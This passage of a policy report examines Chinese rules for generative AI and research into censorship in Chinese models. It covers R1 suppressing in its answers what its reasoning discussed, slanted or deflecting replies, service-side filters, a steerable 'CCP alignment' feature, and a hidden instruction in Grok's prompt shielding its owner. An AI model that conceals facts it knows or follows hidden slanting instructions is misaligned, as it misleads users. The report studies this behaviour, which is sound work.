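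The standard adds that the company should screen what users type and suspend those who repeatedly enter forbidden material. The company should also have enough monitoring staff for the size of the service, and these staff should keep up with national policy. After an important update to the model, the company should repeat its safety assessment. The standard does not define "important", so it is unclear how often developers that change their models every few weeks should repeat the assessment.

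The labeling rules are simpler. An AI-generated picture must carry a visible mark, and its file must contain hidden information such as the name or code of the service that made it. These rules protect people from deception, but they also make it easier for officials to trace a picture they dislike.

The newest rules cover companion chatbots, which act as a friend or partner. In a Japanese translation by the law firm City-Yuwa (2026), the rules define these as services that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and style of communication to provide continuing emotional interaction to the public in mainland China. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), companies must follow content rules, assess the service's safety, take measures against addiction and give extra protection to minors and elderly users. One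 companion service was among the 133 services that completed filing in September and October.

Most of these measures have little to do with protecting the Party. Heavy chatbot use by lonely teenagers is a problem in any political system, and China was early to write specific rules about it.

### Penalties and recent cases

Penalties under the Interim Measures depend mostly on other laws, including the Cybersecurity Law. Since January 2026, that law has allowed fines of up to 10 million yuan for the most serious failures to deal with prohibited content. Where no other law sets a penalty, officials can warn a company, criticise it publicly or order it to correct the problem. If the company refuses, or the case is serious, they can suspend the service.

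The CAC's first draft was harsher. PwC's *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》正式落地* (2023) notes that the final text left out the fines set in the draft itself and the power to end a service altogether. Even the current maximum fine would be trivial for a big developer. DeepSeek, for example, raised more than 10,000 times that amount in its second funding round. Suspension is the more serious threat because it would cut a company off from its users in China.

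In September 2026 the CAC published ten recent enforcement cases, two of them about AI (新华网, *国家网信办发布近期网络安全等领域执法典型案例*, 2026). In one of the AI cases, a Sichuan company ran a program inside the messaging app WeChat that could chat and make pictures. The company had not labelled the output or met the security assessment requirements, and officials ordered the program offline.

In the other case, a Jiangsu company ran two websites that passed users' questions to several large models made by others. It too had skipped the assessment. The local office gave it a warning and told it to correct the problem and deal strictly with the people responsible.

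Officials fined companies or institutions in six of the other eight cases, which involved matters such as data leaks and hacked websites, but in neither of the AI cases. Both AI cases also concerned companies that had avoided the procedure. They show that the CAC punishes those who skip the assessment, but reveal nothing about how it treats a leading developer whose model has passed and then gives an answer that officials dislike. (Penalties against founders personally work differently.)

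The CAC also runs campaigns that affect far more services. 崔 (2026), in *1.4万余款AI产品、2.6万余个账号被处置！网信办出手了*, reported in July that the first phase of one campaign, which began in April, had dealt with more than 14,000 AI products, including websites, apps and agents. Officials also took action against over 26,000 accounts and removed more than 6 million pieces of content. Even at the end of October, the national and local registers together held only about 2,200 entries, so most of the 14,000 products cannot have been on either.

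Private companies do some of the enforcement. In July 2023, two weeks before the Interim Measures took effect, a leading app store removed nearly 100 apps related to ChatGPT and told developers that they lacked the licences needed to operate in China (解 and 赵, 2023, *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析*).

### How much officials can decide

Companies can read the pass marks in advance, which helps the CAC meet the fourth test, that known rules bind the overseer. The categories are much less exact. Officials might disagree about whether an accurate answer about a mining disaster would "harm the national image". Under the standard, answers should also agree with "mainstream perception", and companies must combine foreign and domestic training data "reasonably", but it gives no ratio.

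The Interim Measures don't list grounds for rejecting a service or provide their own appeal procedure. A rejected company could in principle seek administrative review or sue under China's general laws, but it will need the same officials' cooperation for its next model, so it has a strong reason to make the changes they want instead of challenging them. Their power to block releases therefore also gives them some power to direct what the model tells people.

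Chinese scholars have openly criticised some of this vagueness. In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, 董 and 汪 (2026) find that the companion rules define key concepts poorly and do not make clear which companies they regulate. They suggest combining a general definition with a list of examples, and setting separate duties for companies that provide a service directly and those that provide it indirectly.

Developers have some influence over the rules. DeepSeek, MiniMax and the cloud companies of Alibaba and Huawei helped draft the national standard, alongside universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. The companies may have made the tests easier to pass, or officials may simply have wanted their technical knowledge. The list of drafters does not show who argued for what.

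### Models that the public never uses

The Interim Measures apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China. A company that develops a model or uses one internally is exempt as long as it does not offer the model to that public. Selling access through a programming interface counts as offering a service, so the rules cover a developer that does this even if another company runs the chatbot. A chatbot solely for users abroad is exempt.

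The CAC chose this limit deliberately. In *平衡与发展*, 段, 蔡 and 金 (2023) explain that after public comment, the final text, unlike the draft, expressly excluded research and internal use. They argue that this greatly reduced the burden on companies still developing a model and reassured those that wanted to use AI to make their staff more efficient. The limit is reasonable for a rule about public speech, since a model that only its engineers can use is unlikely to spread rumours or insult anyone.

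The Interim Measures leave a much larger gap if the aim is to check a founder. Liang Wenfeng could have DeepSeek train a model that never refuses anything, keep it off the market and let High-Flyer, his hedge fund, use it for trading. The measures would not require him to test the model, file it or tell the CAC that it existed. Other laws, including those on securities and personal data, would still apply. The ethics-review measures that ten government departments issued in April 2026 might also apply. *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (段 et al., 2026) describes them as turning ethical principles into procedures that officials can check.

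## What the content rules do to models' answers

China's national standard sets pass marks for refusing forbidden questions and answering permitted ones, but companies run those tests themselves. Outsiders have to question the models to find out how they behave. Researchers have done so since at least 2023 and generally find that Chinese models avoid sensitive political subjects or repeat the state's position on them. It is less clear how the models come to do this, and therefore how much their answers reveal about who controls them.

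### R1's reasoning and its answers

DeepSeek's R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, so researchers can see what the answer leaves out. For *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara took 646 topics from China Digital Times, which archives material censored in China. In February and March 2025 they asked R1, in Chinese and through DeepSeek's own service, to comment on each topic. They also asked about 20 topics unrelated to China, such as the 2021 blockage of the Suez Canal.

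R1 gave no answer on 12 of the 646 topics. Four of these produced the error message "Content Exists Risk", and the other eight came back blank. On another 72 topics, about 11%, R1 reasoned about the subject but gave an answer that contained none of the topic's words. Counting only missing answers would therefore have overlooked six of every seven suppressed answers. Suppression was most common on legal institutions, politics and history. It never occurred on technology, the environment or the 20 unrelated topics.

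Qiu and colleagues also looked for subtler omissions. They gave R1's reasoning to another DeepSeek model, V3, and treated V3's reply as the answer R1 should have given. Words such as "transparency", "objective" and "fact" often appeared in V3's version but not in R1's. On broad topics, R1 used "innovation" and "enhance" more often than V3 did. Both words are common in the *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper. This comparison is weaker evidence than the 72 evasive answers, where the reasoning and the answer came from the same model, because two models can differ in style for reasons unrelated to politics.

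*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) found that DeepSeek's models refused less often overall than OpenAI's GPT-4.1, but that their refusals were concentrated on China-related subjects, such as freedom of speech and the persecution of intellectuals. Between July and September 2025, their refusal rate was 2.5% in English and 2.7% in Chinese, compared with 3.9% for GPT-4.1.

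### The same model on Amazon's servers

DeepSeek published R1's weights, so other companies can run the model on their own computers. In *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models*, Arbabi and Kerschbaum (2026) used this to compare R1 on DeepSeek's website with R1 on Amazon's cloud service. They asked both copies and six chatbots from Western companies 100 questions on China-sensitive topics.

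There is no agreed list of correct answers to such questions, so the researchers measured how much each model's answers differed from the other models' answers. One method turned each answer into a list of numbers, with similar answers getting similar numbers. The other asked two AI models, GPT-5.2 and a version of Gemini, to score each answer for evasion and one-sided framing on scales of up to ten points.

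On the ten-point scale, R1 on DeepSeek's website typically scored 6 points worse than its peers when GPT-5.2 graded the answers, and 7 points worse when Gemini graded them. Amazon's copy scored no worse than the Western models. On another 100 questions, about sensitive American politics, neither copy stood out.

The simplest explanation is that much of the difference came from something DeepSeek added on its own service, such as a filter or hidden instructions. But Amazon may have used different settings or a slightly different version of R1. The scores also measure distance from mostly Western models, so R1 might have looked ordinary among Chinese ones.

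Other evidence suggests that R1's weights also carry some of the censorship. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (Ko, 2026) cites research in which smaller models that had learned from R1 picked up its political refusals. A filter on DeepSeek's website could not have caused that. Both findings can be true if the weights contain a moderate slant and the website adds to it. R1 is now an old model, and these results describe DeepSeek as it was in 2025.

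### Training data, fine-tuning and filters

A slant can enter a model's answers at three stages. Each would leave different traces.

| Stage | How it changes the answers | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The model learns from Chinese text that censors have already thinned out | Western models lean the same way, and more so in Chinese than in English |
| Fine-tuning | The company trains the model further on examples of approved answers and refusals | The downloaded model keeps the slant, although it knows the facts it leaves out |
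| Filter on the company's service | Separate software blocks a question or an answer | The company's service returns an error where the same model answers elsewhere |

Filters are the easiest to identify. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026), which tested how well models read company reports, found one by accident. Three DeepSeek models refused the same five questions about Kweichow Moutai, a state-owned liquor maker, with the error "Content Exists Risk". The questions were about matters such as revenue, but the company's annual report quotes a speech by Xi Jinping.

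On Moonshot's own service, Kimi K2.6 refused 20 of the financial questions. Twelve concerned Moutai or a state-owned bank. Six concerned Nintendo, whose report contains nothing politically sensitive, so the filter probably made a mistake. The same model answered all 20 when the researchers used it through another company's service.

Fine-tuning can also produce a slant quickly. As part of their audit, Arbabi and Kerschbaum trained one of Meta's small Llama models on a mixture of answers from DeepSeek's website and from Claude. The more DeepSeek answers in the mixture, the further the model diverged from its peers, and a difference appeared after a single pass through the data. A company could therefore create the pattern through fine-tuning, but the experiment doesn't establish that DeepSeek did.

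### A feature for the Party's positions

Some researchers have looked for the slant inside the models. A model represents text as long lists of numbers. A feature is a pattern in those numbers that corresponds to a subject or a kind of behaviour, and researchers can strengthen or weaken it while the model writes.

In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) compared Alibaba's Qwen3-8B with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. They built a tool that separates features both models share from features only one has. They named one of the features found only in Qwen "CCP alignment", after the Chinese Communist Party.

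Qwen refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square when the researchers left the feature unchanged. When they strengthened it, Qwen answered with something close to propaganda, and when they weakened it, the answer became more truthful. They found the same pattern across 30 prompts, using another AI model to rate the answers. The equivalent change had almost no effect on Llama.

Llama also had a national feature, for American exceptionalism. Strengthening it turned a balanced answer into an assertion of American superiority. No American regulator requires Llama to praise the United States, so a feature of this kind can exist without a government order. Jiralerspong and Bricken do not say whether either feature came from deliberate training or from the data.

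The researchers found a similar Party feature in a small DeepSeek model. The finding isn't fully independent, because DeepSeek built that model on Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and the feature may have come from there.

An experiment in Frank (2026), *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, points more directly to fine-tuning. Frank took four downloadable models, one each from Alibaba, Zhipu, DeepSeek and Microsoft, and removed the internal pattern that separates politically sensitive prompts from ordinary ones. Three of the models, including at least two of the Chinese ones, then answered accurately. The fourth mostly made up wrong events. A model cannot recall facts it never learned, so gaps in the training data cannot fully explain the censorship in the models that answered accurately. Those models had learned the facts, and later in their development they learned not to use them.

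### Regulation or Chinese-language data

Western models provide the best evidence that training data matters as well. *State media control influences large language models* (2026), published in *Nature* in July, found that commercial models gave more positive answers about China's institutions and leaders when asked in Chinese instead of English. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, names GPT-4o and Claude Opus among them. The CAC doesn't regulate how OpenAI and Anthropic train their models, so its content rules are unlikely to be a direct cause. China's control of the media can apparently affect these models because they learn from Chinese text.

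In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) examined whether data alone could explain the behaviour of Chinese models. They asked nine models from 2023 and 2025 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, DeepSeek refused about 36% of the time, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32%, and BaiChuan, from a Beijing start-up, 60%. The five American models refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time. Chinese models also made more serious errors. One described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist.

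The Chinese models refused somewhat less often in English than in Chinese, but this difference was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models, which suggests that Chinese-language data was not the main cause of the refusals. Chinese models also refused far less often on 30 less sensitive questions, which makes general technical weakness an unlikely explanation.

ChatGLM, an early Zhipu model released before the Interim Measures took effect in August 2023, refused only 10% of the time, the lowest rate among the Chinese models. This timing also suggests that the rules may have increased refusals, but it is evidence from only one model, and Pan and Xu note that ChatGLM's academic origins might also explain its openness. They say their study does not establish that regulation caused the censorship.

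The test with less sensitive questions has a weakness, too. Censors remove the most material on the most sensitive subjects, so censored training data would also make models' answers worse on those subjects. Frank's result helps with this problem because it suggests that at least some Chinese models have learned the facts but leave them out of their answers.

In February 2026 Ko, a member of Taiwan's parliament, asked 17 models ten questions about Taiwan in both Chinese and English. To pass, an answer had to acknowledge Taiwan's sovereignty and self-government and avoid a list of phrases associated with Beijing. A neutral answer could therefore fail, and France's Mistral Large 3 did little better than some Chinese models.

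| Model | Passes in Chinese, of 10 | Passes in English, of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 | 10 |
| MiniMax M2 | 5 | 6 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 4 | 3 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 5 | 1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen3 Max | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0 | 0 |

DeepSeek Chat did worse in English than in Chinese, the opposite of what Chinese-language training data would suggest. Ko suggests that its developer may have trained it to spread Beijing's views abroad, though he calls this speculative. The evidence is thin because the difference rests on only four questions. Ko's test gives a 4.6% probability of such a result arising by chance, but an exact version of the test, which is better suited to so few cases, gives 12.5%. MiniMax M2 did slightly worse in Chinese, and Qwen3 Max and R1 failed every question in both languages. The large gap between most Chinese models and GPT-5.2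 is much harder to attribute to chance.

### Tests of newer models

The most careful test of recent Chinese models, *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), used 216 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity. They asked for help expressing an opinion or organising people, either in support of the government or against it. Each request had three versions, one set in Chinese cities, one in the cities of a foreign democracy and one in invented cities. Only the cities and the name of the government differed between versions.

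Qwen3.8 Max, Kimi K2.6, Doubao and a DeepSeek model together refused 86% of the requests set in China, 24% of those set abroad and 28.5% of those set in invented places. Kimi, for example, offered a practical plan for a petition in a Canadian city but directed the user to official channels for the same petition in Chinese cities.

The four models also refused a higher share of requests to organise people in support of the government (54%) than of requests to express an anti-government opinion (42%). Liu and colleagues compare this with earlier research on Chinese social media, which found that censors often tolerate criticism but suppress posts that could bring people together. An official worried about crowds would have reason to make a model refuse to organise even a pro-government rally, whereas a founder worried only about offending the leadership would have little reason to do so.

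American models showed a milder version of the same pattern, refusing 23% of the requests set in China and none of those set in a foreign democracy. Models can therefore be cautious about Chinese politics without Chinese regulation, perhaps because organising in China can be dangerous for the user. Liu and colleagues say they cannot determine from their study design what caused the difference in the Chinese models.

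In a repeat of the experiment in Chinese, the gap between requests set in China and those set abroad was 42 percentage points smaller, partly because the models more often deflected, for example by recommending official channels, instead of refusing outright. Deflections made up 23% of political answers in Chinese and 2% in English. The national standard may encourage this, because it penalises a model for refusing permitted questions, but the study did not test that explanation.

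Censorship is harder to count when models deflect or slant their answers instead of refusing. In one model family that Frank studied, refusals fell from 25% to zero over three generations while the slant in its answers rose to the top of the scale. The family was apparently Qwen, the only one in the main set of models with three generations. A single AI judge scored the slant, and AI judges agreed with a human only a little more than half the time on a similar task, so the trend is more reliable than the exact numbers. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) reports a similar shift in models that interpret images.

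*InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3 in July. It asked models to write social media posts on 50 uncontroversial facts, such as Paris hosting the 2024 Olympics, and 50 well-grounded claims critical of China, such as the violent suppression of the Tiananmen protests. It worded the request for each claim in four ways. The table gives the share of requests for which a model wrote a post that kept the claim intact.

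| Model | Uncontroversial claims | Claims critical of China |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 96% | 18% |
| Kimi K3 | 88% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96% | 41% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95% | 77% |
| GLM 5.2 (Zhipu) | 99% | 92% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70% | 83% |

Moonshot's service blocked 55 of the 200 China-critical requests before Kimi K3 could answer them. Even if Kimi had written all of those posts as asked, its share would have risen only to about 52%, still far below 88%. The filter therefore explains part of the gap, and most of the rest comes from the model itself or from instructions Moonshot gives it.

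GLM 5.2 is the exception, because it treated criticism of China almost like any other subject even though Zhipu has to satisfy the same regulator as DeepSeek and Moonshot. All the requests were in English, and GLM might behave differently in Chinese or in Zhipu's own app. Still, the result suggests that Chinese rules do not force every developer to build the same slant into every version of a model.

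### What the answers reveal about control

These tests show that many Chinese models follow state positions, but not who made them do so. Suppose DeepSeek's engineers train a new model to avoid discussing Tiananmen. The model would give the same answer whether Liang Wenfeng ordered this because he agrees with the policy, accepted it reluctantly to get the model approved, or left the matter to his staff.

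Some refusals may not be deliberate. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025), which questioned models about political figures, found that some apparent refusals were models saying they did not know the person. Companies may also go further than officials require. When Liu and colleagues asked Chinese models to sort the requests instead of carrying them out, three of them correctly recognised 95% of the critical opinions as involving no organising, yet the models still refused many of those requests. One possible reason is that companies expect more trouble from a forbidden answer than from an unnecessary refusal.

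There is separate evidence of official pressure. In its account of a 2025 campaign, quoted by Pan and Xu, the CAC credits companies such as 360, a Chinese security firm, with making their models block politically sensitive content more accurately. This comes close to documenting an order, but it concerns companies and does not mention any founder's view.

Whether a founder could have refused depends on the service. Liang could not offer the public in China a chatbot that ignored the content rules, but the rules exempt services that only foreign users can reach. To benefit from this exemption, DeepSeek would need a separate version, which would cost more than running one model for everyone. Some Chinese developers seem to adjust their models to their market. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2026) had 19 models describe 3,991 political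 figures and found that Chinese models aimed at users abroad differed from those aimed at users at home.

### Grok and its owner

Elon Musk's influence on xAI's Grok is much easier to trace. In February 2025, users noticed that Grok 3's visible reasoning mentioned an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. TechCrunch reported the case, which Arbabi and Kerschbaum cite as one reason for auditing companies' influence on their models. An xAI engineering lead confirmed that the instruction had existed and said an employee had added it without approval, and the company removed it. The instruction protected Musk, but there is no evidence that he asked for it.

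In July 2025, Grok told a user that the biggest threat to Western civilisation was polarisation fed by misinformation. Musk apologised in a public post and promised to fix the answer in the morning. The next day Grok named low birth rates, a danger Musk had warned about for years. The new answer alone would prove little, because chatbots can answer the same question differently from one day to the next. Together with the promise, it is good evidence that the owner's opinion reached the model. Musk did not need a regulator's consent to change Grok's answers.

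The tests of Chinese models contain nothing like Musk's post. Their slant also differs in that it appears in models from companies with different founders and owners. Liang, Moonshot's Yang Zhilin and Alibaba's managers are unlikely to have each developed a personal objection to petitions in Chinese cities. The slant is better explained by shared rules, shared data or both than by the founders' personal views.

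A Chinese founder's own influence would be easier to spot on subjects where the state has no strong position, such as the founder's business. Arbabi and Kerschbaum ran this kind of test on Meta, using 50 questions about the company. Meta's own chatbot typically scored about 2.5 points worse than its peers on the ten-point scale, while the downloadable version of Llama 4 did not stand out. The same method would work for DeepSeek, with questions about Liang and High-Flyer.

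## How the state reaches companies and founders directly

A Chinese founder whose models follow every content rule may still need official permission to accept American investment, list the company's shares or travel abroad. Officials can also influence companies through Party organisations inside private firms, financial market rules, and favours such as access to chips. They can use all these powers even when the state owns no shares in the company. Some of the powers have a basis in published law, while others are known only from accounts given to journalists.

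### Party organisations in private firms

Article 30 of the Party constitution, in China Daily's (2023) English text, requires a Party organisation in every enterprise, including private firms, that has at least three full Party members. Article 18 of the National People's Congress' *Company Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) also requires companies to provide the "necessary conditions" for the organisation's activities.

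A Party organisation's powers depend on who owns the firm. In state-owned enterprises, it discusses and decides major issues under the Party constitution. In private firms, it oversees compliance with the law, leads the trade union and promotes the firm's healthy development. It has no vote on which model to train and cannot dismiss the chief executive, so on paper a Party branch at DeepSeek could not overrule Liang Wenfeng.

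A branch could still help officials gather information and pass on instructions. Party members must carry out the Party's decisions, and a higher Party body must approve the branch's choice of secretary. A branch that disagrees with an order may ask the higher body to revise it, but if that body insists, the branch must obey and not object publicly. An engineer who belongs to the Party could therefore receive instructions from both the founder and the branch. The engineer might report an undisclosed retraining that regulators would otherwise miss, though there is no public evidence that this has happened at an AI developer.

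A founder who is a Party member owes the Party the same obedience. WireScreen's *Built and Owned* (2026), a study of corporate records, counts seven Party members among 52 leading figures in Chinese AI. One is a chief executive and the rest are officials or laboratory directors. The true number may be higher, because membership is not always public. Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, had been famous for years before the *People's Daily* revealed in 2018 that he was a member.

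It is unclear whether DeepSeek has a Party branch, but it probably has enough Party members to need one. It had about 130 employees in early 2025. The Party has about 100 million members, roughly one Chinese adult in eleven, so DeepSeek would have about 12 if its staff were typical. Exovera's profile of DeepSeek, which draws on company registrations from January 2025, names an executive director and a supervisor but no Party secretary. This is weak evidence against a branch, since company registrations do not normally list Party posts.

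In April 2018, China's broadcasting regulator ordered ByteDance to permanently close Neihan Duanzi, its app for sharing jokes. The founder, Zhang Yiming, publicly apologised the next day and promised to build socialist core values into the company's technology, strengthen the Party's work there and increase the number of content reviewers from 6,000 to 10,000. ByteDance already had a Party committee when the order came, but the committee had evidently not kept Zhang out of trouble. The case suggests that a Party organisation may become more important after another body, here the regulator, has punished the founder.

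### Investors and passports

In March 2025, about two months after R1 made DeepSeek famous, The Information reported that the government of Zhejiang, DeepSeek's home province, had begun requiring potential investors to pass a screening before meeting the company's leaders in person. The report cited two people with knowledge of the situation and did not identify a legal basis. Liang could therefore no longer decide alone which investors to meet. The screening may have had little effect on him, because DeepSeek was not raising outside money at the time and no public report names an investor whom the province turned away.

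The same article reported that DeepSeek's executives had restricted foreign travel for some of its AI researchers. The Decoder's *Chinese AI jewel Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns* adds that employees working on the models had to hand over their passports, but says it was unconfirmed whether the order came from the company or the authorities. If Liang imposed the rule to stop rivals from hiring his staff, he was using his own power over employees, whereas an official order would have limited his power too. China's Passport Law forbids anyone to withhold a passport unlawfully, so an employer that did so without an official order might be breaking the law.

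Bloomberg's *China said to expand travel curbs to top AI talent* reported on 26 May 2026 that government agencies had begun requiring some people at private AI firms, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, to get approval before going abroad. Officials choose these people, who include founders, executives and researchers, for their importance to the country rather than their rank. Previously, some AI engineers had to report their travel plans but did not necessarily need permission.

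| Measure | Who imposed it |
|---|---|
| Screening of DeepSeek's would-be investors, early 2025 | The Zhejiang government |
| Travel limits on some DeepSeek researchers, early 2025 | Company executives, according to The Information; The Decoder treats this as unconfirmed |
| Warnings to leading AI founders and researchers against visiting the United States, 2025 | Chinese authorities, without an outright ban |
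| Vetting of investors in DeepSeek's 2026 funding rounds | Liang and his team |
| Approval of foreign travel by selected AI staff, May 2026 | Government agencies |

Bloomberg's sources did not say which law the agencies were using. One possibility is the Exit and Entry Administration Law. It lets central government departments stop a citizen from leaving if the departure might endanger national security or interests, a standard that could cover almost any leading AI researcher.

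A founder on the list can no longer fly to a conference or a meeting with foreign customers without an official's consent. Each request also gives officials a chance to ask for something in return, although there is no evidence that they have done so. The rule may also weaken employees' ability to check founders, because an employee who objects to a founder's order will find it harder to leave the country and speak about it from abroad.

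### American capital

Officials have also limited whose money founders may accept. Bloomberg's *China to curb US investment in tech companies after Meta deal* reported in April 2026 that agencies including the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state's main planning body, had told several private technology firms to reject American capital unless the government explicitly approved it. Moonshot and StepFun were among them. According to the same report, regulators had also decided to bar ByteDance from letting shareholders sell to American investors without approval.

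These instructions were private, and the companies did not comment on them. A founder cannot easily challenge such an instruction, because there may be no published rule to cite in an appeal. Under the instructions, Yang Zhilin could still run Moonshot and raise money from others. He was then seeking, at a valuation of about $18 billion, to raise up to $1 billion, and the company's May round brought in more than that.

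American law also makes it hard to tell how much Beijing's intervention has cost founders. Since 2025, the United States has restricted American investment in some Chinese AI companies, so founders might never have received some of the money that Beijing told them to refuse.

If American investors stay away, Chinese public money may become more important. WireScreen traced 18.1% of Moonshot's Beijing operating company to 18 government bodies, none of which was a direct shareholder. A ban on some foreign money can therefore make a founder more dependent on domestic sources, which the state can influence, even if these holdings give officials no votes.

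### How Beijing undid the sale of Manus

The NDRC's instructions followed the sale of Manus, an AI agent that can browse the internet and write reports. The start-up behind it, Butterfly Effect, began in China in 2022 and had offices in Beijing and Wuhan. In April 2025, a month after Manus appeared, the American venture firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment in the company. That summer Butterfly Effect moved to Singapore and laid off dozens of people in China. Meta bought the company in late December for about $2 billion.

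Beijing reacted after the deal had closed. According to Caixin's *China Orders Reversal of Meta's $2 Billion Manus Deal* (2026), the commerce ministry announced a government assessment on 8 January. In March the Financial Times reported that the authorities had barred two of the founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, from leaving China. On 27 April the NDRC prohibited foreign investment in Manus and told the parties to withdraw from the acquisition. Crellin's *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus* (2026) describes the NDRC's statement as one line long.

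Meta replied that the transaction "complied fully with applicable law", according to MLex's *China orders Meta to unwind Manus deal amid tech transfer concerns* (2026). Meta had already absorbed Manus's operations, so the order was much harder to carry out than a refusal in December would have been. The law firm O'Melveny (2026) compared unwinding the deal to unscrambling eggs.

The legal basis was China's security review of foreign investment, which the NDRC and the commerce ministry lead together. The International Bar Association's *The Meta-Manus deal* explains that the review covers direct and indirect investments in China, including purchases of a domestic company's shares or assets. Moving the company to Singapore had therefore not put the sale safely beyond Beijing's reach, especially while two of its founders were in China. The Foreign Investment Law makes the outcome of a security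 review final, so a founder who disagrees has no ordinary appeal.

In June, The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026) reported that early backers, including Tencent and the venture firms HSG and ZhenFund, planned to buy Manus back for $2 billion. Manus was considering becoming a joint venture incorporated in China. By August, Meta was preparing to undo the purchase completely, according to ChinaTechNews' *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). Manus told users that it would operate independently again and delete some of the data they had created since the sale. It is unclear whether Xiao and Ji are free to travel again.

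The founders lost the right to choose their company's owner, and at least for a time they could not leave the country. Officials objected to an American company owning Manus, and nothing in these reports suggests that they also objected to how it worked or wanted it to do something else.

### Permission to list

The China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC) controls access to the stock market, so it can block a founder from taking a company public even if the founder controls every vote. For a listing in Shanghai or Shenzhen, the exchange reviews the application and the CSRC must then register the offering. Since March 2023, Chinese companies that want to list abroad, including in Hong Kong, have had to file with the CSRC and complete its process before they can sell shares.

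This power has already made founders reorganise their companies. After Beijing limited Hong Kong listings by businesses with an offshore parent company, StepFun dismantled its offshore structure in April 2026. Bloomberg's sources said the restructuring could take months and result in a large tax bill. Moonshot was still considering the same change in August, according to WireScreen, and had made it by the time it filed for a listing in September.

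Listing approval matters most to founders who need public investors. Liang has already raised large sums without listing DeepSeek, so a refusal would not immediately leave him short of money. But his investors may be counting on the planned listing, and employees with shares may want to sell them. Once DeepSeek applies, the CSRC can ask questions that those investors could not, and delay the listing if it dislikes the answers.

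### The Ant Group case

The best-known use of this power stopped Ant Group's stock market listing, which would have been the largest in history. Ant, a financial company that grew out of Alibaba, runs the payment app Alipay. In 2020 Jack Ma controlled Ant through a small company that acted as general partner of two partnerships, which together held just over half of Ant's shares. Liang controls DeepSeek in much the same way.

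On 24 October 2020, Jack Ma gave a speech in Shanghai in which he accused Chinese banks of having a pawnshop mentality and called the international banking rules an old people's club. Ant Group was about to raise around $34 billion by listing in Shanghai and Hong Kong. On 2 November, four financial regulators summoned Ma and two of Ant's executives. The Shanghai exchange suspended the listing the next day, two days before trading was due to begin, and Ant then halted the Hong Kong listing. The Wall Street Journal reported that Xi Jinping had personally decided to stop the offering.

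Regulators also had a financial reason to act. Ant arranged about 2.1 trillion yuan of loans to consumers and small businesses, but banks and other investors supplied about 98% of the money. On the day they summoned Ma, regulators published draft rules that would have made online lenders supply at least 30% of any loan they made jointly with a bank. Ant's typical share of a 10,000 yuan loan would have risen from about 200 yuan to at least 3,000, so Ant would have needed far more capital and would have lost more if borrowers defaulted.

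Ma largely disappeared from public view until 20 January 2021, when he spoke to rural teachers by video. In April the central bank announced that Ant would become a financial holding company under its supervision. That month the competition regulator fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan for abusing its market power.

On 7 January 2023, Ant announced that Ma would give up control. He and nine other people, including managers and an employee representative, would vote their shares independently. Ma's share of the votes fell from 53.46% to about 6.2%, although no shareholder's economic interest changed. In July, regulators fined Ant and its subsidiaries 7.12 billion yuan for violations including failures in consumer protection and corporate governance.

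| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ma's share of the votes | 53.46% | About 6.2% (January 2023) |
| Actual controller | Ma | Nobody |
| Value of Ant | About 2.1 trillion yuan at the planned listing price (2020) | About 567 billion yuan in a share buyback (July 2023) |

Regulators did not cause all of the roughly 73% fall in Ant's value, because Chinese technology shares in general also fell sharply over those years. It is also unclear how far regulators forced Ma to give up his votes. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2022 that they had not demanded the change but had endorsed it. Ma may have decided that Ant would do better without him in charge, but he had already seen regulators stop the listing, rewrite the lending rules and punish Alibaba, so he was hardly choosing freely.

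The change also made a quick return to the stock market harder, because exchanges require a company's control to have been stable for a set period before it lists. That period is three years on Shanghai's main board, two years on its STAR Market and one year in Hong Kong.

Ant's case shows that a general partner's votes offer little protection against a determined regulator. Those votes kept other shareholders from removing Ma, but they could not force an exchange to list Ant or a financial regulator to approve its business. Liang has less to fear from lending rules because DeepSeek is not a lender, but his hedge fund is a financial company and therefore subject to financial regulation.

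### Trading rules and High-Flyer

High-Flyer is a quantitative fund, which uses computer models to choose its trades. The securities regulator can therefore affect Liang's income without regulating AI. That income paid for DeepSeek until 2026.

Chinese exchanges began requiring reports on computerised trading in 2023. Regulators became stricter in February 2024, after share prices fell and many small investors blamed quantitative funds. The exchanges barred one such fund, Lingjun, from trading for three days after it sold about 2.6 billion yuan of shares within a minute. That May, the CSRC published rules for the whole industry, which took effect on 8 October. Before it trades by computer, a fund must report its accounts, the source and size of its money, its type of strategy and its software. High-frequency traders face closer monitoring and may have to pay higher fees. The exchanges later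 defined high-frequency traders as accounts that place or cancel at least 300 orders in a second or 20,000 in a day.

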